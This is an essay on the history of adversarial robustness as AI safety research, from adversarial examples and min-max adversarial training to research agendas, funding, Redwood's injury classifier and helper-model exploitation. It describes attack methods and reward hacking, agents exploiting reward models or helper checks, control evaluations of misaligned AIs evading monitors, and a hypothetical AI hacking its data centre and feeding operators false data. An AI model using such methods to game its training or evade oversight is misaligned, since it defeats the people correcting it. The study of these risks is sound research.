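# Adversarial robustness as AI safety research, from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

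## Adversarial examples and their small place in "Concrete Problems", 2013 to 2018

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine learning model performs on inputs that an adversary has chosen. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately chosen or altered so that a model gets it wrong. Makers of spam filters have dealt with such inputs for decades, since spammers rewrite their messages until one gets through. Adversarial robustness became a large academic field after 2013, when researchers found that a change too small to see could make the best image classifiers of the day misidentify an object.

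AI safety is the attempt to keep AI systems from doing unintended harm. One of its main concerns is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Researchers have disagreed for about a decade over whether work on adversarial robustness helps with either. People on both sides tend to start from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a commonly cited research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. The paper gave adversarial robustness a small and unusual place, though many remember the subject as one of its five problems.

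### Small changes, large errors

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r that would make a neural network give an image x a label l of their choosing, while keeping every pixel of x + r in its legal range. They could only solve this approximately, but their method worked on every image they tried. The network AlexNet gave the label "ostrich" to altered photographs whose originals it had labelled correctly, though the two versions looked the same to a person.

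The networks were much more vulnerable to deliberately chosen changes than to random noise. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they still classified 51% of images correctly under random noise that made the digits hardly readable, but deliberately chosen changes about sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero. Changes computed against one network also caused a second network of a different size to misclassify 20.3% of digits, while somewhat larger random noise caused it no errors. This transfer between models matters for security because an attacker can practise on their own model.

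In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used only arithmetic to argue that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Early guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Suppose a model multiplies each of its 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. If they raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, for a total of 1.0. If they choose the signs at random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total is 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.03. The effect is about thirty times smaller, although each input changes by the same amount.

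In general, with n inputs, an average weight of size m and a limit of ε on each change, the score moves by εmn. With ε and m fixed, the change in the score grows in proportion to n, and photographs have far more than 1,000 inputs. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size, measured by a mathematical norm, stays below a fixed limit. Most academic work assumes this kind of perturbation. The norm in this example is the max norm, which is the largest change to any single input.

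Deep networks are not linear, but they are close enough to it that the same trick works. The attacker computes how the model's loss (its error score in training) responds to each input, and moves every input by ε in whichever direction makes the loss worse:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here η is the perturbation, J the loss, θ the model's parameters, x the input and y its correct label. Goodfellow and his co-authors named this the fast gradient sign method. In their best-known example, the network classifies a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a change to each pixel no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

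The linear account also offers an explanation for transfer, since models that learn similar weights should be vulnerable in similar directions. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that the linear account did not explain all of the errors. Theorists were still studying adversarial examples in 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* addressed the type of network most associated with images.

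### Training against the attack

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means attacking the model and training it on the examples the attack finds. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one network's error rate on their adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training the network with random noise of the same size made little difference, leaving the error rate at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another. This is roughly what one would expect, because the positive and negative effects of random noise mostly cancel out.

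Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea down as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \operatorname{E}_{D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta \in S}\, L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, S is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance every change of at most ε per pixel. The inner "max" represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible for a given input x with correct label y. The expectation E averages that worst-case loss over examples drawn from the data distribution D. The outer "min" represents the designer, who chooses the parameters θ to make this average as small as possible. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the "max".

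Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking many small gradient sign steps, moving the input back into the permitted set whenever a step took it outside. For a handful of images, they repeated this search from 100,000 random starting points each. The searches kept ending at similar losses, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Against the strongest attacks they ran, their best networks kept an accuracy of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach". However, a low value of the formula only indicates protection against the changes in S, and someone has to decide which changes to include.

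### Five problems about accidents

In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to show machine learning researchers that safety contained problems they could run experiments on. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". In these cases, a designer builds a system for some objective, and the system instead does harm that nobody was trying to cause.

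They named five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might cover the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, even though it can't keep asking people what belongs to them.
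- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits the robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

In the last item, "robustness" means robustness to distributional shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Amodei and colleagues write p0 for the training distribution and p* for the test distribution. They want a model trained on p0 to often perform well on p*, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Their examples are a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings and then used with background noise, and a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap.

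The methods that "Concrete Problems" reviews suit that kind of problem. One assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same while the mix of inputs changes. It weights each training example by p*(x)/p0(x), where p0 is the training distribution and p* is the new one, so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. The estimate becomes too noisy to be useful unless p0 and p* are close together. Someone who deliberately picks inputs that almost never occur in the training data is about the worst case for such a method.

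*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) also criticizes the emphasis on design, comparing three of the five problems with real failures. In one, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 after its software failed to identify a person crossing outside a crosswalk. American accident investigators gave the cause as Uber's "inadequate safety culture", because managers could review how the test drivers behaved but rarely did, even though the failure resembled a technical problem from the list. On this view, the 2016 taxonomy leaves out organizational failures as well as attackers.

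"Concrete Problems" mentions attackers near the end, in a section on related efforts that follows the five problems. The section lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as neighbouring topics, with one line on security about what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system. A footnote distinguishes security problems, such as a criminal fooling a face recognition system, from abuse, such as a criminal training their own hacking system. Amodei and colleagues say they strongly support work on security, but they set it aside as a different class of problem from accidents.

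### The way in through reward hacking

Adversarial examples do enter the agenda proper, but under reward hacking, and there the adversary is not a person.

Amodei and colleagues list six ways reward hacking can arise, one of which they call "Abstract Rewards". The score in a video game is easy to compute, but a reward for leaving an office in a state its owner would approve of depends on an abstract concept, which designers will probably have to train a neural network to recognise. Such a network was later called a reward model, meaning a model trained to predict human judgements, whose scores are then used to train another model. Because neural networks have adversarial examples, there will probably be situations that the reward model scores very highly and a person would not. Training an agent to raise the reward model's score will tend to push the agent towards those situations.

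Training the agent therefore plays the role of the attacker in the inner half of the min-max formula, with the reward model as the target. This can happen without anyone intending harm, which is why "Concrete Problems", a paper about accidents, covers the subject.

"Concrete Problems" proposes ten remedies for reward hacking, one of which is a three-sentence entry headed "Counterexample Resistance". The entry recommends borrowing from existing research, chiefly adversarial training, but says that this kind of resistance "can only address a subset of these potential problems". The cleaning robot shows why. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can shut its eyes, and a perfectly robust vision system would correctly report that no mess is in view. If the reward tracks how much bleach the robot uses, it can pour bleach down the drain, and a meter would correctly record the amount.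 A more robust measuring device would not help in either case, because the designers measured the wrong thing.

Another remedy on the list, "Adversarial Reward Functions", is arguably closer in spirit to adversarial training. The reward function would itself become an agent and search for situations that the system rates highly but a person rates low. "Concrete Problems" adds that this agent would have to be more powerful, in some subtle sense, than the agent it checks. The paper's suggested experiments for reward hacking involve agents that can tamper with their own perception, and test neither idea. In 2016, the claim that robustness research would help with reward hacking was plausible, but it was not tested until later.

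Adversarial robustness was not one of the five problems, and the people involved were consistent about this at the time. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), the co-authors' announcement of the paper, described the robustness problem as getting classifiers to show "appropriate uncertainty" on new kinds of images. Amodei (2017) listed the five problems on a slide in *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* and called the last one just "Distributional Shift".

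The confusion may come partly from a blog post published the following month, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). The post recommended working on adversarial examples because they "represent a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term, and a reader could easily take that phrase for a reference to the agenda. The post argued, more modestly, that while safety researchers usually worry about agents much more intelligent than people, adversarial examples are evidence that even simple present-day algorithms behave in ways nobody intended.

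Lists of AI safety problems were changing by November 2017, when *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, treated robustness to adversaries and robustness to distributional shift as separate problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) later made robustness one of its four headings.

### Who is the attacker?

Meanwhile, research on defences had grown enormously, and researchers presented much of it as security work. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked what security problem it was solving. Goodfellow was one of the five authors, so the criticism came partly from within the field.

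They found that well over fifty papers shared a set of "standard rules". Under these rules, the attacker receives an example drawn at random from the data, may add a perturbation whose norm is at most ε, and wins if the model gets the perturbed example wrong. To see whether real attackers ever work under these rules, they grouped attackers by what inputs each could submit.

| Type of input | What limits the attacker | Case given by Gilmer and colleagues |
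|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Must start from a given example and change it undetectably | None they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Must start from a given example, and may change anything except its content | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | May submit anything that looks real to a person | Voice command hidden in an advertisement |
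| Content-constrained input | May submit anything that carries a certain payload | Email spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | May submit anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The boxing match example shows how far real attackers depart from the standard rules. A pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view fight to people who haven't paid, while an automated system checks for copies of the broadcast. The pirate has to keep the fight watchable but has no reason to hide the alterations, because the viewers want the stream to work and will tolerate odd cropping or a large border. Pirates already altered broadcasts in such ways, for example by filming a television screen. A defence against changes of at most ε per pixel doesn't protect against any of these alterations.

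The standard example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no expertise and works every time. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

They also went back to the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks confined to S, the set of perturbations it was trained to resist. When they changed the background pixels as much as they liked but left the digit alone, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single random line across the image also fooled it, typically within about six tries. S had left out the attacks that a person with no training in machine learning would try first.

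Their discussion of who moves first also helps separate this subject from distributional shift. If the attacker has to commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the attacks form a fixed, hostile distribution p*, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the attacker moves second and computes inputs from the finished model, p* changes every time the defender retrains.

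An agent that games a learned reward fits the standard rules no better than the pirate does. It is not given a starting example and does not have to stay within ε of one. Of the attackers in the table, it most resembles the unconstrained one, so the argument from reward hacking gives little support to the kind of robustness that most of the field was measuring.

Gilmer and colleagues described their scenarios as sketches and did not dismiss research on small perturbations. Goodfellow had intended the norm-bounded setting as an easily scored toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 the best ones did not seem to. He still disagreed with his co-authors on some points, arguing that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more than how common such errors are. In a footnote, he also defended small-perturbation research that helps explain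 how deep networks fail, as basic research that might later be relevant to security.

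## The 2021 agenda and the grants behind academic work

Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had written "Concrete Problems" with four others, helped to write a second agenda five years later. Their co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, then a graduate student at Berkeley, and Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher known for breaking other people's defences against adversarial examples. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) has a separate section on adversaries under one of its four main headings. By then the charity Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was already paying university groups to study adversarial robustness as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

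### A test for what counts as safety

Hendrycks and colleagues define machine learning (ML) safety research as research meant to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Almost any useful work could fit that definition, so they narrow it to exclude faults that would disappear as models improve. They concentrate on cases where they expect safety to fall as models become more capable, and on problems likely to get harder within the decade for some other reason.

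They name four problems:

- Robustness: models should withstand adversaries, unusual situations and "Black Swans", which are rare events with extreme consequences.
- Monitoring: operators should be able to detect malicious use, know when to trust a model's predictions, and discover abilities or hidden functions that nobody expected.
- Alignment: models should represent human values that are hard to write down, and pursue them safely.
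- Systemic safety: machine learning should help with dangers in a model's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and bad decisions by institutions.

A footnote illustrates most of this division with the example of a wet floor. Systemic safety is like a fan that dries the floor faster. Monitoring is like a warning sign that keeps people away from the hazard. Robustness is like the lower risk that young adults face compared with the elderly, because a fall does them less damage. Alignment, unlike these three, makes the system itself less hazardous.

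The robustness heading has two parts, one on rare events and one on adversaries. The part on rare events starts with the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and set off a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. It also gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to cope with a stop sign on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in the hand of a traffic officer. Nobody is trying to fool the car in these cases, unlike in the adversarial examples literature, where a vandal alters the sign. The part on adversaries deals with inputs that somebody has designed to deceive.

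Rare events pass the paper's own test fairly easily, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect future systems to work in larger and more connected environments, with more feedback loops and therefore more extreme events. Their case for adversarial robustness is shorter and rests mostly on defences failing to keep up with attacks. That shows the problem is unsolved, but it doesn't explain why more capable models would make it worse. The paper's best explanation is in its later section on alignment.

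### Why defence against adversaries counted as safety

One reason is that companies use neural networks to detect computer intruders and malware, and an attacker who can disguise their behaviour from the network gets through. Hendrycks and colleagues return to this under monitoring, where they want anomaly detectors to catch people who use AI for social manipulation, weapons research or hacking. Such people have an incentive to try strategies the detector has never seen, and may use machine learning to evade it. A safety measure that relies on a model to detect threats is only as good as that model's performance on inputs from people trying to evade it.

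The other reason concerns objectives. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "proxy gaming" for what the 2016 agenda called reward hacking. They tell the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. They also cite an agent that learned to score highly in a boat racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue, essentially as Amodei and colleagues did in 2016, that an agent trained to raise a neural network's score has an incentive to exploit the network's errors. They conclude that designers should make learned reward functions adversarially robust and regularly test them for loopholes.

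This argument does fit the test about capabilities, because a more capable agent can search more outcomes and find errors that a weaker one would miss. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues warned that this kind of robustness would solve only part of the problem. In 2021, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called progress in robustness and monitoring "key to mitigating proxy gaming" and did not repeat the warning. It still treats objectives that measure the wrong thing as a separate problem, under their own heading, and its remedy for them is to learn better approximations of what people value. The paper is a list of research directions and reports no experiment on whether a more robust reward model trains a better-behaved agent.

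The paper's table of hazards combines the two reasons in one category, adversaries and deception, which covers any "person, system, or force" that sets out to attack, subvert or deceive. The adversary may therefore be a criminal or the AI system itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that the two halves of robustness might merge, because a system built to withstand the worst environment an adversary can devise may also do better in a bad environment that arises by chance.

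### The warning about small perturbations

Hendrycks and colleagues agreed with a 2018 paper they cite, by Gilmer and colleagues, that the field had concentrated too much on norm-bounded perturbations. They put this mildly, writing that researchers "may wish to avoid focusing too heavily on any one particular simplification". Their examples, malware and copyright filters, are similar to those in the 2018 paper.

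"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls for more work on attacks that are visible to a person and on attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance. It also calls for more realistic assumptions about the attacker's access to the model. Many published attacks require full access to the network's internals, but a real attacker may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. If a company keeps its model private, defending it against someone who gets few or no queries may be practical.

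Defenders also have advantages that the standard set-up leaves out. A self-driving car has several cameras, so an image altered to fool one may not match the images from the others. A defence could also keep adapting after deployment, whereas most existing ones stay fixed while the attacker experiments.

However, the same list of directions also covers most of what the field was already doing, such as better adversarial training, more training data, new architectures, and certification (proving mathematically that no attack of a given kind can change the model's answer). A researcher who worked only on small perturbations could find their own project in the agenda.

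In an appendix to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", Hendrycks and colleagues rate twelve problems on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Only adversarial robustness gets the lowest mark for neglectedness, which means it is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. They add that robustness to unforeseen adversaries is still "fairly neglected". By these ratings, one more researcher would probably add less to adversarial robustness than to most of the other problems, unless they worked on unforeseen attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues also caution that newcomers may do better on popular problems that are ready for work, and that the neglected problems would soon be crowded if everybody followed the ratings at once.

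### What changed from 2016

| In "Concrete Problems" (2016) | In "Unsolved Problems" (2021) |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Alignment, as "unintended consequences" |
| Reward hacking | Alignment, as "proxy gaming" |
| Scalable oversight | No heading; related ideas appear under honest outputs and proxy gaming |
| Safe exploration | No heading; a benchmark for it appears under unintended consequences |
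| Distributional shift | Robustness, as rare events; detecting it goes under monitoring |
| Attackers, set aside as a security matter | Robustness, as a named problem |

The 2021 agenda also added problems with no real counterpart in the earlier one. One was backdoors, which are faults that an attacker plants during training and triggers later. Another was emergent capabilities, which designers discover only once a model is large enough or already in use. A third was systemic safety, whose proposals included AI tools for patching insecure code and forecasting political events.

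Hendrycks and colleagues describe robustness as one of the themes that "extend" the 2016 agenda. This is accurate for rare events but generous for adversaries, which had only a small place in the earlier paper. Someone who read the 2021 paper first could easily suppose that adversarial robustness had been on the list from the start.

### Open Philanthropy's university grants

Most of the grant money came before the agenda appeared in September 2021. In July 2018, Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $100,000 for work on machine learning security by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. The short announcement gives more reasons than any of the later ones. In it, Open Philanthropy described security research as a study of the worst-case performance of learned models, and therefore a promising way to check that a model is "doing the right thing" in general. It also praised Tramèr, predicted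 that excellent security work would be very important for AI safety, and called the grant a "small nudge" to the field in a direction it liked.

Open Philanthropy increased its support for adversarial robustness research in 2021. Its grants typically ran for three years and went to a professor or an early-career researcher. The largest went to Aleksander Mądry at MIT. Open Philanthropy described its purpose as "adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety" and added only that the grant fell within its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. It repeated the phrase in one announcement after another without giving the reward model argument or any other explanation of how robustness would improve safety.

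Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, published similar notices. *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* covers both adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation (performance on data unlike the training data). A follow-on grant to UC Santa Cruz covered the salaries and other costs of two graduate students, according to *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*. According to *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*, when Chaowei Xiao moved to Wisconsin, the unspent $180,707 of a $200,000 grant moved too.

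| Date | University | Researcher | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Stanford | Boneh and Tramèr | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2021 | MIT | Aleksander Mądry | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2021 | Tübingen | Wieland Brendel | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2021 | UC Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
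| February 2021 | UC Berkeley | Dawn Song | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2021 | Tübingen | Matthias Hein | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2021 | Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2021 | Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2021 | Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| August 2021 | UC Berkeley | Aditi Raghunathan | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |
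| October 2021 | Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2022 | Carnegie Mellon | Aditi Raghunathan | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2022 | Arizona State | Chaowei Xiao | $200,000 | Good Ventures |
| January 2023 | UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | $114,000 | Good Ventures |
| February 2023 | Tübingen | Matthias Bethge | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |

These sixteen grants add up to $6,375,856, of which about $5.0 million dates from 2021. Total funding for robustness was higher, because this sum leaves out grants that also covered other subjects. For example, Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists $1,111,000 for Steinhardt's students to work on robustness, value learning and other topics.

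Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras, who with two colleagues wrote the 2017 paper that turned adversarial training into a min-max problem, together received about $2.5 million, or 39% of the total. That paper did much to establish the norm-bounded setting that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. The grant announcements don't specify any kind of attack, so they don't show whether the money funded more work in that setting. Several recipients were also good at showing that defences fail. Tramèr, Brendel and Mądry had written a paper with Carlini on attacks adapted to particular defences, which the 2021 agenda cites as evidence that defenders were falling behind.

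### The funder, the fellowship and the agenda

Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning at more length on the page for its AI Fellowship, which defines alignment as the problem of building AI systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended", even once they are far more capable than their designers. The page sorts promising research into reward learning, reliability and interpretability, which is the study of how models work inside. Reliability includes good performance on inputs generated "adversarially in order to manipulate" a system. An unreliable system might learn its objective incorrectly, according to the page, a reason for concern that the grant announcements leave out. The list of research areas drew on advice from machine learning researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, among others.

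Under this definition, a project on adversarial inputs was already alignment research. The 2021 agenda is stricter because it puts robustness and alignment under separate headings, then argues that they are connected.

Open Philanthropy funded two of the people who wrote the agenda. Hendrycks held one of these fellowships while working on "Unsolved Problems", as its acknowledgements disclose, along with a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Steinhardt's lab had the Berkeley grant. Open Philanthropy also reimbursed Steinhardt and three colleagues $2,351 in technology costs for studying robustness to unforeseen adversaries, the neglected part of the subject that the agenda later recommended. None of this suggests that anyone paid for a conclusion, but the agenda and the grants are not independent judgements that adversarial robustness belonged to AI safety, because both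 came from a fairly small group of people who already shared that view.

### Other funders

Governments funded similar work as security research. CPS-VO's *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* describes an award from NSF's cybersecurity programme to MIT, running from August 2018 to July 2021, to study whether machine learning can resist malicious tampering. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a Maryland team $3.2 million to study attacks on models during training and use, according to the University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award*. That award alone is half the size of Open Philanthropy's sixteen grants combined. Academic research on adversarial robustness would have existed without the safety label, and it is hard to know how much work the label added.

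NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) was a joint programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, with a planned budget of $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The solicitation opens with a sentence very close to the first line of the 2021 agenda's abstract, about systems that grow in size, acquire new capabilities and enter high-stakes settings. It then calls for robustness to extreme events, monitoring for anomalous behaviour, and methods for inspecting a model's internal logic.

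It then excludes the other half of robustness: "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". NSF gave no reason, but a likely one is that it had a cybersecurity programme. The first round of awards totalled $10.9 million, according to NSF. The largest programme to adopt the agenda's language treated adversaries much as "Concrete Problems" had in 2016, as a worthwhile subject that belonged elsewhere.

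### The 2025 call for proposals

By 2024 Open Philanthropy had begun to shift its interest towards language models. That March it gave $45,000 to a project led by Stephen Casper on latent adversarial training, in which the attack alters a model's internal activations instead of its input.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was far bigger. It offered roughly $40 million over five months across 21 research areas, and individual grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. A star marked the funder's favourite areas, and a dagger marked those where applicants faced a high bar. Eight areas had stars, and half of these were in a group of five called "adversarial machine learning":

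- Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment (starred): finding inputs that lead a language model agent to competently pursue something its developers tried to prevent. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse.
- Control evaluations (starred): testing whether misaligned AIs could get around the systems that monitor and restrict them.
- Backdoors and other alignment stress tests (starred): planting a fault in a model on purpose, then checking whether standard alignment methods catch or remove it.
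- Alternatives to adversarial training (starred): trying newer techniques, including latent adversarial training, where ordinary adversarial training falls short.
- Robust unlearning (no star): removing dangerous knowledge, for instance of virology, from a model so thoroughly that nobody can recover it.

None of the five areas had a dagger, which marked only more transparent architectures, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy cautioned that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew well and did not rank areas by importance. It also pointed applicants to other funders, including Schmidt Sciences' SAFE-AI programme and the UK government's AI security institute.

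By the time of the call, "adversarial" had come to mean something rather different from what it meant in most of the field that the 2021 grants supported. The call describes exercises in which a blue team tries to make an AI system follow a safety specification with very high reliability, and a red team looks for cases where the system violates it. Open Philanthropy considered this kind of testing necessary to make catastrophic failure unlikely. None of the 21 areas is about image classifiers or small perturbations, and none mentions the robustness of learned reward models, which was the 2021 agenda's main link between adversaries and alignment. The closest to that topic is an unstarred area on AIs that trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores.

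Adversarial training was the field's main remedy, but according to the call, neither it nor the best of the other alignment techniques had produced language model agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals. This judgement was about language models, not the earlier university grants, but it explains why the funder now wanted alternatives.

The call especially encouraged work on harmful inputs that might come up in ordinary use, without an attacker. In September 2025, Ohio State University's data analytics institute, TDAI (2025), announced that the computer scientist Huan Sun had received two grants under the call. One funds research on AI agents that operate a computer and go against their user's intentions even when the input is benign.

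## Does robustness help in training and overseeing AI?

Open Philanthropy assumed in its grant announcements that adversarial robustness would improve AI safety. According to the AI researcher Alex Ray, much of the academic field assumed the same. He recalled whole rooms of conference posters on attacks and defences in which changes to the input were limited to a size ε. Nearly all of the posters claimed that the work would help with safety, alignment, robustness or generalisation, and Ray thought nearly all of them were wrong.

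Ray also doubted that adversarial training would lead to aligned AI, even without the limit of ε. On this view, it mainly makes models more capable. A team finds errors it could have predicted and removes them by training the model on them, but the errors the team can't see remain. Many versions also need a lot of computing power, which gives an advantage to developers who skip them. Ray also offered what he called a wild conjecture, that adversarial training removes some adversarial examples but probably creates others of a different kind. Ray conceded that a strong enough adversary, with a wide enough range of attacks, might eventually produce a model that nobody could exploit.

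The worry about undetected errors is hard to refute, because a team that has fixed every failure it found has no known failures left to examine. One response is to search much harder for failures by paying people to attack the system with any input they like.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried this in 2022. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe a system that had to continue a story without describing an injury to any character. A language model trained on fan fiction took three sentences and generated a fourth. A classifier then estimated how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury, and blocked it if the estimate was above a threshold. The researchers counted any injury that got past the classifier as a catastrophe.

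Redwood's violent fan fiction task stood in for situations where a single failure could be disastrous and where people can check tens of thousands of outputs during training but not the hundreds of millions that a system produces in use.

The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, then put it through three rounds of adversarial training. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples to produce more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words in a snippet and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's estimate.

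After adversarial training, contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure. The average rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. Adversarial training brought no measurable gain on ordinary text. In a fresh set of about 100,000 snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them, including the version with no adversarial training. Most of the reliability came from a very cautious threshold of about 0.2%. The threshold also blocked roughly a quarter of harmless snippets, but the system could propose another sentence, and raters liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

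One result counts against Ray's conjecture. Snippets written to fool the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the final classifier's failures were "largely preexisting" rather than caused by adversarial training.

The team became more pessimistic after the paper came out. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler reported that a colleague had used the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to let it through. Finding this example took about 40 minutes. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline, such as a passing hint that somebody had slit a throat the day before, so this blatant failure was much worse than the averages suggested.

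Redwood Research said that it had fallen well short of its aim and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. Its own choices could explain the result, so it didn't conclude that adversarial training fails. Its instructions had steered contractors towards borderline cases, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples it received. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks. This is close to Ray's fear that a classifier would learn to handle the errors people showed it and not necessarily any others.

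Redwood also came to think that it had picked the wrong kind of task. A classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a bigger model would miss fewer. Alignment researchers worry about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs in and feeding its operators false data. A system with that much skill would also be able to refrain. The team therefore expected such failures to be easier to train away, and still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches.

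### Models that supervise other models

Redwood was studying a filter that people attack. In March 2023, Adam Gleave and Euan McLean of the safety nonprofit FAR AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that the more important attacker is the AI system in training. Their argument generalises the one about reward models in the 2016 and 2021 agendas. They pointed out that most plans for aligning a powerful "main" system rely on "helper" systems to train or check it. If the main system learns to exploit the helpers' errors, the plan fails.

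They rated five kinds of plan by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how strongly it would be pushed to do so. They gave a high risk rating to training on a learned reward model and to scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult to judge unaided.

Iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model that imitates people answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself and a new model then learns to imitate the results, got a medium risk rating. Such a model would have good information about its own weaknesses but little incentive to exploit them. Plain imitation of people got a low to medium rating because there is no score to inflate, though it stops at roughly human ability. Auditing tools got the same rating as plain imitation because the main system can't learn to beat a check that developers run only once. The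 risk rises if developers adjust the training and rerun the check whenever the system fails.

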